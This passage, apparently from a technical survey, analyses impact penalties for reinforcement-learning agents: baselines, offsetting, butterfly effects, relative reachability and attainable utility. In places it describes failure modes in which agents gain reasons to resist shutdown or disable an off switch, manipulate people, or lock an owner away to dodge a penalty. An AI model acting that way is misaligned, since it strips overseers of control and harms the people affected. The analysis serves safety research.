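Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting, since the agent undoes its own earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by whether the effect being undone is part of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and nobody wants the draught, so it should undo that effect. Keeping the vase off the belt is the purpose of the rescue, so the agent should not put it back.

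None of the three baselines makes this distinction. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. The starting-state baseline gives the right result in both examples, because both vases were whole at the start, but it brings back interference. Vika describes the choice as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding unwanted offsetting. Because the stepwise baseline doesn't account for the agent's earlier actions, it is good at avoiding unwanted offsetting but bad at penalising delayed effects.

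Stuart Armstrong commented on the post that the car example shows a need for more information about what things mean, since a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad and a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should handle this by giving the pedestrian's death a much larger penalty, because it eliminates many more options, and that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, including the pigeon's flight. This seems right for the car, because the agent has already incurred the penalty for the pedestrian's death, however large, by the time it reaches the light.

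Another commenter, adamShimi, proposed comparing both possible next states with the current one. A death is a bigger change from the present than braking is, so the car would stop. Alexander Turner liked the idea but objected that it would make agents resist shutdown, because a running agent would count letting itself be switched off as a very large change. The stepwise baseline does not penalize accepting a shutdown that would happen anyway.

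### Rewarding the finished state

Both the post and the paper on future tasks address this by returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task remains done, so the agent loses reward if it puts the vase back. The door needs no such treatment, because the episode ends at the shop and the task reward doesn't depend on the door.

Lindner and colleagues' three objections to this remedy are not equally strong. The first is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to justify side effects, which applies only in some cases. Let r be the reward per step for the finished state, d₁ the deviation that the finished task itself causes at each step, and d₂ the deviation that a side effect adds. To prevent offsetting, the designer needs r > λd₁. If the agent can't finish the task without the side effect, it will cause the side effect whenever r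 > λ(d₁ + d₂). With r = 1, λ = 0.5 and d₁ = 1, it accepts any side effect whose deviation is smaller than that of the rescue itself. The designer could reduce r to just above λd₁, but would then have to know d₁ quite precisely. If the agent can finish equally quickly without the side effect, it prefers to do so at any r.

The second objection, that many tasks have no finished state, only limits the remedy's scope. The third is that the remedy gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and the off-switch calculation shows how strong that reason can be. A reward of 1 for each step after completion is worth 1/(1 − γ) to an agent that stays on, or 250 at γ = 0.996, and nothing to an agent that is off. In effect, the designer has added the auxiliary goal from the off-switch example to the task. A designer could limit the reward to a fixed number of steps, but the agent would again have a reason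 to offset once the reward stopped.

Going back to the inaction baseline also has a technical drawback. The penalty at step 40 depends on what the world would look like after 40 steps of inaction, so the agent has to know how long the episode has lasted, and the penalty is no longer a function of the current state and action alone. Krakovna suggests two solutions: the designer can pick one state at random from the inaction rollout and use it as the baseline throughout, or compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a simulation of the agent's whole policy with a simulation of inaction. She acknowledged in reply to a commenter that the second solution requires a complete model of the environment. The first requires only a model of what happens under the no-op.

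### Restarting the comparison less often

For tasks where the designer can't reward finished states, Krakovna proposes restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward, rather than at every step or never. After the rescue, the baseline is a world where the vase is off the belt and the agent does nothing more, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. On the way to the shop, the agent earns no reward until it arrives, so the baseline is still the undisturbed house with the vase intact, and the agent has a reason to close the door. The baseline world keeps changing after each restart. Krakovna points out in the comments that freezing it at the rewarded state would turn it into a starting-state baseline and bring back interference.

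This handles both examples correctly, but only if rewards are rare. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the comparison restarts at every step, which gives the stepwise baseline again. Designers often add small intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and each would trigger a restart. A restart also makes everything that has happened so far part of the baseline, so the penalty needs an inaction rollout at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch effects that haven't happened yet.

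Naiff and Goel suggest a fixed window of τ steps. The agent chooses a policy for the whole window instead of a single action, and that policy is compared with inaction over the same window. A window of one step gives the stepwise baseline, and a window as long as the episode gives the inaction baseline. They argue that an incentive to offset in the short term may be desirable, since people generally want temporary disruption cleared up, and that even unwanted offsetting does less harm when it comes soon. The robot would close the door if the window covered both the opening and the closing. But a robot that could rescue a vase and put it back within the same window would still do so, because the window separates effects by how soon the agent can undo them rather than by whether they belong to the task.

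### Rollouts that include the agent's plans

Lindner and colleagues also question the stepwise method's assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. Under this assumption, an agent that takes off for a jump can't prepare its landing, so the simulation predicts a fall that the agent plans to avoid. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy from the actual state and using inaction only for the baseline.

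This would give the desired result for the door if the measure counted only losses. An agent whose policy was to close the door would receive no penalty for opening it, since the vase survives in the simulation, while an agent whose policy was to walk away would receive a penalty of λ. With the numbers above, the agent would get 7 for closing the door and 4 for leaving it open. The rescued vase would also be safe, because taking it off the belt and leaving it off causes no loss, while putting it back does.

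This approach has two problems. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door again incurs a penalty, so the agent leaves it open. But if it counts only losses, the agent has no reason to accept shutdown, because disabling an off switch increases its attainable utility. The agent would also be penalized for planned effects before they happen. If a cooking agent plans to break an egg in ten steps, the broken egg appears in the simulation of its plan but not in the baseline at each of those steps, so the agent is penalized repeatedly for the same egg. This loses one of the main advantages of the stepwise baseline, which counted each effect once.

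### A causal test

Lindner and colleagues also propose identifying the effects of the task directly from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. If the task is to reach a particular goal state, the task's effects are the children of that state, meaning the nodes it points to. A suitable baseline would keep the agent from interfering with those nodes and let it undo anything else.

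In the belt example, the goal is to have the vase off the belt. The vase being whole later is a child of that goal in the graph, so the agent must not offset it. In the door example, the goal is to be at the shop. The open door comes before the goal in the graph, and the broken vase follows from the open door, not from the agent's arrival, so the agent may close the door.

The test needs an accurate causal graph, which is difficult to get in any environment complicated enough for side effects to be hard to list. It also works only for tasks with a goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle other tasks, though they think causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and rewards to a causal graph, could provide the mathematics.

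A consequence of finishing the task may still be unwanted. Suppose the robot puts the rescued vase down in a doorway, where someone is likely to trip over it. The hazard and the vase's survival both follow from the vase being off the belt, so the test would protect both. Krakovna's criterion was whether an effect is part of what the designer wanted, and a causal graph doesn't contain that information.

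### Penalising only the final deviation

A different approach is to let the agent deviate from the baseline for a while and refund the penalty if it returns. Naiff and Goel describe such a method, the distance-impact penalty, from *All's Well That Ends Well* by Griffin and colleagues (2022). The designer chooses features of the world and a distance between lists of feature values. Let Dₜ be the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at step t. The penalty for the action at step t, before multiplication by λ, is

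Pₜ = γDₜ₊₁ − Dₜ

The agent pays when it moves away from the baseline and gets a refund when it moves back. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted penalties add up to

P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹P_{T−1}

= (γD₁ − D₀) + (γ²D₂ − γD₁) + … + (γᵀD_T − γᵀ⁻¹D_{T−1})

= γᵀD_T − D₀

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The actual and baseline states are the same at the start, so D₀ is zero. This leaves only γᵀD_T, the discounted deviation at the end of the episode.

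This works well for the door. If an open door counts as a deviation of 1, opening it incurs a penalty of γ, and closing it at the next step incurs a penalty of −1, which is −γ after discounting. The two cancel, so the agent gets no overall penalty for opening and closing the door, but it is still penalized for a vase that is broken at the end.

Unwanted offsetting becomes weaker but doesn't disappear. In the ten-step rescue with λ = 0.5 and no discounting, an agent that keeps the vase safe now ends with 9.5, because the vase is whole at the end and broken in the inaction baseline, while an agent that puts the vase back ends with 10. The advantage of putting it back has shrunk from 4 to 0.5. If the extra movement lowers the agent's total by 1, the agent leaves the vase alone at any λ below 1, whereas the ordinary inaction penalty required λ below 0.125. The limit also no longer tightens as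 the episode gets longer.

The method needs a baseline that goes back to the start of the episode. With the stepwise baseline, D_T would compare the final state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action, so its earlier actions would not be penalized.

It also needs an episode that ends fairly soon. With γ = 0.996, the factor γᵀ is 0.92 after 20 steps but only 0.018 after 1,000, so an agent that can prolong the episode can shrink its penalty. If the episode never ends and the distance is bounded, the total penalty approaches zero whatever the agent does. Effects that arrive after the last step, such as the breaking of a vase that is still falling when the episode ends, don't count unless the designer adds a rollout there.

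Finally, the refund treats every temporary change as harmless. This is reasonable for a door left open briefly, but a robot could also lock its owner in a room to keep him out of the way, let him out on the last step, and end up with no penalty if the chosen features had returned to their baseline values by then.

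## What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines compare the agent's actual state with one in which it did nothing. In a gridworld this is simple, because the designer can include a no-op among the available actions. Elsewhere, an agent may be carrying or steering something when it stops acting, so the comparison depends on what the designer means by stopping. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that doing nothing in the real world is "not so well defined", which makes impact penalties harder to use in realistic environments.

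### Never switched on, or idle for one step

Armstrong and Levinstein leave the agent out of their baseline, which is a world where the attempt to switch it on fails. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X. Because ¬X could really happen, the agent can estimate what the world would be like afterwards. The designers would probably try again, though, so the ¬X world would soon contain a running agent too. Armstrong and Levinstein also want to seal the agent in a box so that nobody can see whether it is on. Otherwise, people's reactions to a working agent would count as part of its impact.

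With a no-op baseline, the agent is switched on but idle. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. If people walk around a robot standing in a corridor, the robot is penalized under Armstrong and Levinstein's definition but not under a no-op baseline, because people walk around it in the baseline world too.

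The no-op can take various forms. In Naiff and Goel's example, the agent outputs an empty string. For a robot, Amodei and colleagues considered not moving any actuators, but noted that suddenly stopping is hardly passive if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

### A car on a winding road

A moving car needs constant control, so the definitions of inaction give very different results for driving. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives along a winding road where a no-op at any point leads to a crash. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) describe a worse possibility in *SafeLife 1.0*. If the baseline is a car that nobody is steering, the agent may conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel.

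The deviation measure determines which of these happens. Suppose an unsteered car leaves the road within one step, and the measure adds 1 for each of three features that differs from the baseline: whether the car is wrecked, whether the coffee has spilled, and whether the car is away from home.

| Action | Stepwise no-op | Never left the garage | Following the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer carefully | 2 | 1 | 0 |
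| Steer and spill the coffee | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Let go of the wheel | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Under the stepwise baseline, careful driving has the largest deviation and crashing has none. If the measure counted only damage, that whole column would be 0, and the coffee would not affect the penalty. Inaction rollouts don't solve the problem, because a car that steers through this bend and then does nothing crashes at the next one. Both simulated futures therefore end with a wreck and spilled coffee.

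The garage baseline, which is inaction from the start, ranks the three actions correctly, although every trip incurs some penalty. But it works only if the agent starts in the garage. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent might take over a moving car from a human driver, in which case inaction from the start also leads to a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better baseline, but they add that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. A crane, for example, would need a different rule from a car.

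### What people expected the agent to do

In an online exchange with Krakovna about driving, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested comparing what somebody does with what the affected person expected. He was trying to predict what people would call an impact on them, not proposing a baseline for a penalty. This comparison usually agrees with the stepwise baseline, since nobody expects a particular stranger to steal their wallet.

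The two baselines give different results for driving. The stepwise baseline compares other drivers' behavior with their suddenly falling unconscious, which would cause accidents and a huge traffic jam. By this standard, everyone who keeps driving normally has a huge impact on you. If the baseline is what you expected to happen, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who falls unconscious has a large one.

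Krakovna replied that inaction from the start would mean that the other drivers had never left their garages. Shah objected that the roads in this baseline would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, because people's lives aren't divided into episodes.

Krakovna replied that an expectation is a counterfactual too. Finding out what people expected takes a lot of information from them, and they may not have had one definite expectation. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to code his baseline, and suggested that perhaps no natural baseline exists.

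Another weakness of basing a penalty on expectations is that they adapt to the agent. If a delivery robot scratches a parked car every week, the neighbours will come to expect it, and the robot will no longer be penalised for the scratches.

### What happens by default and what is safe

The baseline is hard to choose partly because people want it to describe two things, what happens by default and what *should* happen. Krakovna (Vika on LessWrong) wants it to describe what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. Describing what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact penalties are meant to avoid.

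Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither its environment nor itself. Experts can sometimes write such a policy, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties can be used for tasks like driving. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting from a known safe policy that performs poorly and improving on it. In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the designer choose a reference policy, measures harm relative to it, and proposes searching for a safer one. Overman and Bayati's conservative baseline action also belongs to this group.

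For a cleaning robot, standing still is both the default and safe, so the distinction hardly matters. For the car, the default is a crash, so a designer who wants sensible behaviour has to choose a safe policy as the baseline instead. The agent can then be penalised for doing nothing. If the safe policy would lift a vase off a conveyor belt, an idle agent deviates from the baseline when the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the inaction baseline gives no incentive to interfere in a deterministic world, and their proof holds for any baseline policy. But it only shows that an agent without a task has no reason to depart from that policy, so if the policy itself interferes with people, the agent may too.

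Another option is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate to a human at every step. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. In a car, a human driver would take the wheel, which avoids the crash as long as a competent driver is always available. But Kosoy's reference is a level of performance, so a designer would still have to work out which state of the world to compare with.

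A designer might also train a model to imitate a trusted driver and use the imitation as the safe policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that if the imitation is a Bayesian model of the trusted policy, staying close to the imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the trusted policy. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large if the agent often does things that the policy it is compared with would hardly ever do. Suppose the trusted driver would never swerve in a certain situation, but the imitation, trained on too little driving data to rule swerving out, gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. For an agent that always swerves there, the divergence from the imitation is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, while the divergence from the trusted driver is infinite.

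### Clinginess and other people's reactions

After defining inaction, a designer must still decide which later events to attribute to the agent. Turner calls an agent "clingy" if it avoids causing side effects and also stops other people from causing them. The robot that takes away the sushi under the starting-state baseline is clingy. Under the inaction baseline, an agent can still be clingy about anything people do in response to it, such as unpacking a parcel it has brought indoors.

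Turner illustrates the difficulty with a forest fire. An agent might light the fire itself, persuade somebody to light it, accidentally incite somebody to light it, start a chain of events that leads somebody to light it, or cause it through a butterfly effect. In all five cases, the fire happens if the agent acts and doesn't happen otherwise, so a simple comparison with inaction gives the same penalty.

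Turner tried to construct a comparison that leaves out other people's choices. Let m be the agent's plan, ∅ doing nothing, and h(m) what a human does after seeing the agent carry out m. The simple comparison penalises

effects(h(m), m) − effects(h(∅), ∅)

The human may behave differently in the two terms, and the agent incurs a penalty for that difference. Turner's first correction was to have the human behave in the same way in both:

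effects(h(m), m) − effects(h(m), ∅)

This works if the human's options don't depend on what the agent has done. But suppose the agent pushes a vase towards a human, who then decides to break it. In the scenario the second term describes, the human tries to break the vase while it is still out of reach. The vase survives, so the agent is still penalized for the human's decision.

Turner's final version makes a separate comparison for each of the agent's turns, and counts an effect only if it also occurs when the agent completes its plan. Without that condition, an agent that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would incur a penalty for breaking it. The number of simulations grows with the number of turns rather than the number of people, but the method assumes the agent can identify everyone involved and predict their behaviour perfectly.

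Turner concluded that penalizing the agent for people's reactions involves a trade-off, because the penalty gives it a reason to stop people from acting, but without the penalty it has a reason to manipulate them. One commenter doubted that the penalty would give the agent a reason to stop people from acting, since stopping them is itself a large effect. That seems right for people's ordinary activities, which continue in the inaction baseline, but not for their reactions to the agent, which don't occur in that baseline.

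### Why a single alternative history fails

Butterfly effects like the one that caused the fire are a general problem, because in a chaotic environment almost any action eventually changes almost everything. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor events could have decided such a close election.

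If the baseline is one particular history, however, a different election result or a different storm counts fully as impact. Lindner and colleagues explain that this gives the agent a strong incentive to do nothing. A designer can lower the penalty weight until the agent starts to act, but the penalty may then be too weak to prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions. It matters more for typical actions, such as moving around, than for rare ones, such as firing a weapon, because the agent needs typical actions for nearly every task. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because chaotic change also affects large-scale features such as the weather.

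If an impact penalty ignored butterfly effects, the agent could use them deliberately without being penalized. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna considers an agent that serves apricots in order to change somebody's vote. She thinks agents probably shouldn't cause butterfly effects even when the results are good, because people couldn't understand why the agent was acting as it did. But she says researchers have no good definition of butterfly effects.

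### Comparing probabilities instead

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing what could be predicted in advance. Let V be a list of features of the world, and v one possible set of values for them. Their simplest measure is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such set:

R = max over v of | P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X) |

For example, suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30% whether or not a robot moves, but any movement re-randomizes the weather, so that rain in the actual world is independent of rain in the baseline world. If the robot takes a step, the probability that it rains in exactly one of the two worlds is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the robot seeds the clouds and raises the chance of rain to 80%, that probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Comparing single histories therefore does little to distinguish taking a step from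 changing the weather on purpose. Comparing the chances of rain in the two worlds gives a difference of 0 for the step and 0.5 for the cloud seeding.

The same measure distinguishes the two breakfasts. If the agent can't tell how apricots will affect the vote, the probabilities stay the same. If it knows that they raise Alice's chances from 50% to 90%, the difference is 0.4. The distinction relies on the agent's ignorance, as Armstrong and Levinstein recognise. An agent that could predict the weather perfectly would give rain a probability of 0 or 1, and the problem of single histories would return.

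The designer also has to average before taking the difference. Naiff and Goel treat the baseline state as random, and one measure they offer is the expected size of the largest difference between the actual and baseline features. In the rain example, this measure gives 0.42 for taking a step, the same as comparing single histories. The designer can't simply use KL divergence either, because the AI is on in every world of one distribution and off in every world of the other, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded alternatives, but leave open whether they would work.

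Penalties based on attainable utility partly account for randomness, because a Q-value is an average over possible outcomes. If the chance of rain is 0.3, a goal worth 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise has a value of 0.3 whether or not the robot takes a step. But the penalty compares only one average per goal, so it misses an action that replaces a certain reward of 0.5 with an even chance of 0 or 1.

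Averaging can also hide impact. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of the person with a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, an agent could stop the person every time and break the vase itself in one ninth of the cases where the person would not have knocked it over. The vase would still break 10% of the time, so comparing only the probability that it breaks would show no impact. Fixing the simulation's random seed, as they suggest, would reveal both actions.

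These arguments concern different kinds of chance. Whether the person walks in doesn't depend on small movements by the agent, so it makes sense to hold that fixed. The weather does depend on them, and fixing the seed wouldn't keep it the same once the agent moved. A penalty for realistic environments would probably have to fix the first kind of event and average over the second, which again requires a definition of butterfly effects.

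Wainwright and Eckersley also compare distributions, but to score agents rather than train them. Their environment, SafeLife, is a gridworld based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each cell lives or dies. SafeLife adds "spawners" that create living cells at random. When an episode ends, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps and records how often each type of cell occupies each square. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies, which measures how much cell density would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. One long run can substitute for many separate ones because SafeLife patterns either settle down or keep changing rapidly.

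With 1,000 samples, random error still makes two runs without any agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, and this error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Wainwright and Eckersley reserve the measure for testing because it requires a full simulation of the environment and because agents trained on it would overfit to the test.

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues proposed a training penalty that would compare how probable each state is under the agent's actions with how probable it is under the baseline's, averaging over all disturbances the agent didn't cause. They knew of no implementation, and nobody appears to have published one since.

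## Deviation measures based on reachability and attainable utility

Measuring deviation from the baseline literally, by how much matter the agent has moved, badly misjudges which impacts matter. Naiff and Goel retell the case of an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift within a billion years. Killing all humans would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Tracking large objects instead of atoms doesn't help, because planets are large objects too.

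The two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, compare what the agent can do in the actual state with what it could do in the baseline state.

### Reachability and unreachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor, which can differ from the one used for the task reward. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729.

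If γ = 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and undiscounted reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. Suppose a robot can glue a broken vase, and each attempt takes one step and works half the time. It will succeed sooner or later, so the undiscounted reachability of the mended vase is 1. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, because each attempt takes time and some fail. If the robot has only enough glue for one attempt, the two values fall to 0.5 and 0.45.

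The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, which is high when the agent can't easily get from the actual state back to the baseline state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

The undiscounted version penalises only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also penalises changes that take time to reverse. When the host of AXRP objected that a robot could mend the vase, Krakovna answered that discounting covers this case, since the state with an intact vase takes longer to reach than if the robot had walked around the vase. If mending takes ten steps, the unreachability of that state is 0.65 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.10 with γ = 0.99.

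This calculation counts only the time it takes to reach a state. A state may be one step away but require a large loss of reward, as when the robot could replace the vase at once by spending its owner's savings. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such losses.

### The box in the corner

A small gridworld shows a flaw in the unreachability measure. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back.

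The designer wants the longer path, but unreachability gives the agent no reason to take it. After pushing the box to the right and back, the agent stands on the other side of the box from where it began, so it can't restore the exact starting state. The reachability of that state is 0 after the push on either path, so unreachability is 1. Discounting makes no difference, because a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0 at any γ. Since the penalty is the same on both paths, the agent takes the shorter one at every penalty weight.

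Krakovna conceded in the interview that the example could look like an artefact of a toy environment, but she thinks it reflects the important fact that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall has lost one direction of movement, while a box in a corner has lost them all. Unreachability doesn't measure these degrees, so it is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

Newer measures can have the same fault. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares how a person acts with and without an AI adviser. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference the adviser makes to the probability of any event. The paper lists as a weakness that this distance ignores how different two outcomes are. If the adviser's words guarantee that somebody does something they otherwise would not have done, the distance is 1 whether they move a cup or burn down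 a house.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues explain the fault another way in their paper on future tasks. Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state amounts to assuming that the only possible future task is going back to the start. If the agent has already made that task impossible, the reward gives it no reason to preserve its ability to do anything else.

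Relative reachability takes every state into account:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 ), summed over all states s

|S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula takes the reachability from the baseline, subtracts the reachability from the actual state, and replaces the result with 0 if the agent has gained reachability. It then averages these losses. The measure is 0 if the agent can reach everything at least as easily as it could from the baseline.

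In the box world, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. As an invented example, suppose that all 100 states of a room are reachable from the baseline and that reachability is undiscounted.

| Push | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, into the corner | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
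| To the right | 70 | 1 | 0.3 |

If the longer path earns 2 fewer units of reward and the penalty applies once, the agent prefers the longer path when 0.6λ > 2, or when λ is above about 3.3.

The exact calculation is slow because, as Turner and colleagues point out, it needs the reachability between all |S|² pairs of states. A room in which 20 objects can each be whole or broken has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a smaller set of representative states.

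In a large environment, the agent may also be unable to reach a given state exactly even though it can get very close. A version of reachability based on similarity covers this case. The designer chooses a distance δ between states, and a state at distance δ from the target scores e^(−δ), which is 1 for an exact match and about 0.37 at distance 1. The reachability of the target is then the highest discounted average of this score that the agent can achieve. If any two different states are infinitely far apart, this gives ordinary reachability.

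### How much the tenth vase costs

Relative reachability is more sensitive to magnitude than unreachability, but less so than it first appears. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four possible states. If both vases are whole in the baseline and the agent breaks the first, it can still reach two of the four, so the undiscounted measure is 1/2.

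Their example stops at two vases, but the calculation extends easily. A room with n breakable vases has 2ⁿ states, and an idle agent could reach all of them. After breaking k vases, the agent can reach only the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states in which those k are broken. The deviation is therefore

d = 1 − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

however many vases the room contains.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
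|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Each broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the penalty for breaking a hundred is just under twice the penalty for breaking one. This matters when the task requires some breakage. Suppose λ = 10 and a cook has to break five eggs, each of which counts like a vase. Breaking a vase after the eggs adds 10 × 2⁻⁶, or about 0.16, to the penalty, whereas breaking it first would add 5. If walking around the vase reduces the cook's reward by 2, the cook will avoid the vase before breaking the eggs but will break it afterwards.

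Discounting doesn't prevent this. Each further vase then adds γ/(1 + γ) times as much as the previous one, slightly less than half. Restarting the comparison at every step doesn't prevent it either, because the formula still averages over all 2ⁿ states, most of which were already unreachable.

The effect comes from giving every complete state of the room the same weight. Attainable utility lets the designer choose other goals instead, such as one for each vase that is met by putting flowers in it. Breaking k of n vases would then make k of the n goals unattainable. The average loss would be k/n, so breaking the tenth vase would add as much to it as breaking the first.

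### Attainable utility

Reaching a state is only one kind of goal. The attainable utility measure lets the designer choose any set of auxiliary goals, and averages the changes in their attainable utility:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ | Vᵣ(s′ₜ) − Vᵣ(sₜ) |, summed over all auxiliary goals r

𝓡 is the set of auxiliary goals, and Vᵣ(s) is the attainable utility of goal r in state s. The measure comes from attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, who state the penalty for actions instead of states:

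Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |, summed over all auxiliary goals i

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Since the penalty consists of Q-values, the agent can learn it by ordinary trial and error, and Turner and colleagues prove that this learning converges.

To see how the penalty works, take a robot with a vase directly in front of it. It has three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 on completion. Putting the vase on its shelf would take three steps, reaching a window four, and returning to the door three. Whether the robot walks through the vase or around it, the next step brings it closer to the window and further from the door. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are:

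| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step around the vase | Step through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on its shelf | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Reach the window | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Return to the door | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Penalty before scaling | 0 | 0.146 | 0.875 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is about six times the penalty for walking past it. Walking past is harmless, but it is still penalized because it changes how soon the robot could reach other places. Turner and colleagues found that a low γ penalizes movement heavily for this reason. Raising γ to 0.996 changes the penalty to about 0.008 for walking past the vase and 0.996 for breaking it.

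Turner and colleagues motivate the method with everyday examples. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and someone who spends an hour reading can't use that hour to learn woodwork. If the attainable utilities of unrelated goals tend to change together like this, a penalty based on auxiliary goals can protect the correct goal even when it isn't one of them.

Alexander Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) makes the same point about scale in the 2018 post that introduced the idea. An AI that produces one paperclip can still do almost anything else, while an AI that turns the planet into paperclips can't. The post also offers a theorem that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it changes the attainable utility of at least one other goal. This guarantee is limited because the theorem covers all computable goals, and the affected goal may not be on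 the designer's list.

Both measures also use the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's. TurnTrout considered measuring what humanity can attain, but judged that this would be complicated and that using the agent's own attainable utility led to better behaviour. However, an action can reduce what people can do without much changing what the agent can do. If a tall robot moves its owner's medicine to a shelf that only the robot can reach, the owner loses access to the medicine, but the robot's own abilities hardly change.

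### A common form

Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as special cases of a single formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s) ), summed over all sources of value x

A source of value x is anything that assigns a value Vₓ to states, and wₓ is its weight. The summary function f determines how gains and losses count. The difference inside f, written z, is positive when the agent has lost value compared with the baseline and negative when it has gained value.

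| Measure | Sources of value | Vₓ(s) | Weight | f(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | the baseline state only | reachability of that state from s | 1 | max(z, 0) |
| Relative reachability | every state | reachability of that state from s | 1 / number of states | max(z, 0) |
| Attainable utility | chosen reward functions | most reward attainable from s | 1 / number of functions | absolute value of z |

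Unreachability fits because the baseline state is fully reachable from itself, so z is 1 − R(s; s′). Naiff and Goel note that unreachability resembles attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, except that the goal changes whenever the baseline does.

Relative reachability is nearly the same as attainable utility with one reward function per state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, provided the agent can collect each reward only once. Otherwise an agent that stayed in the state would keep collecting the reward, and the state's value would be 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. Turner and colleagues capped the values at 1 for this reason when they compared the two methods.

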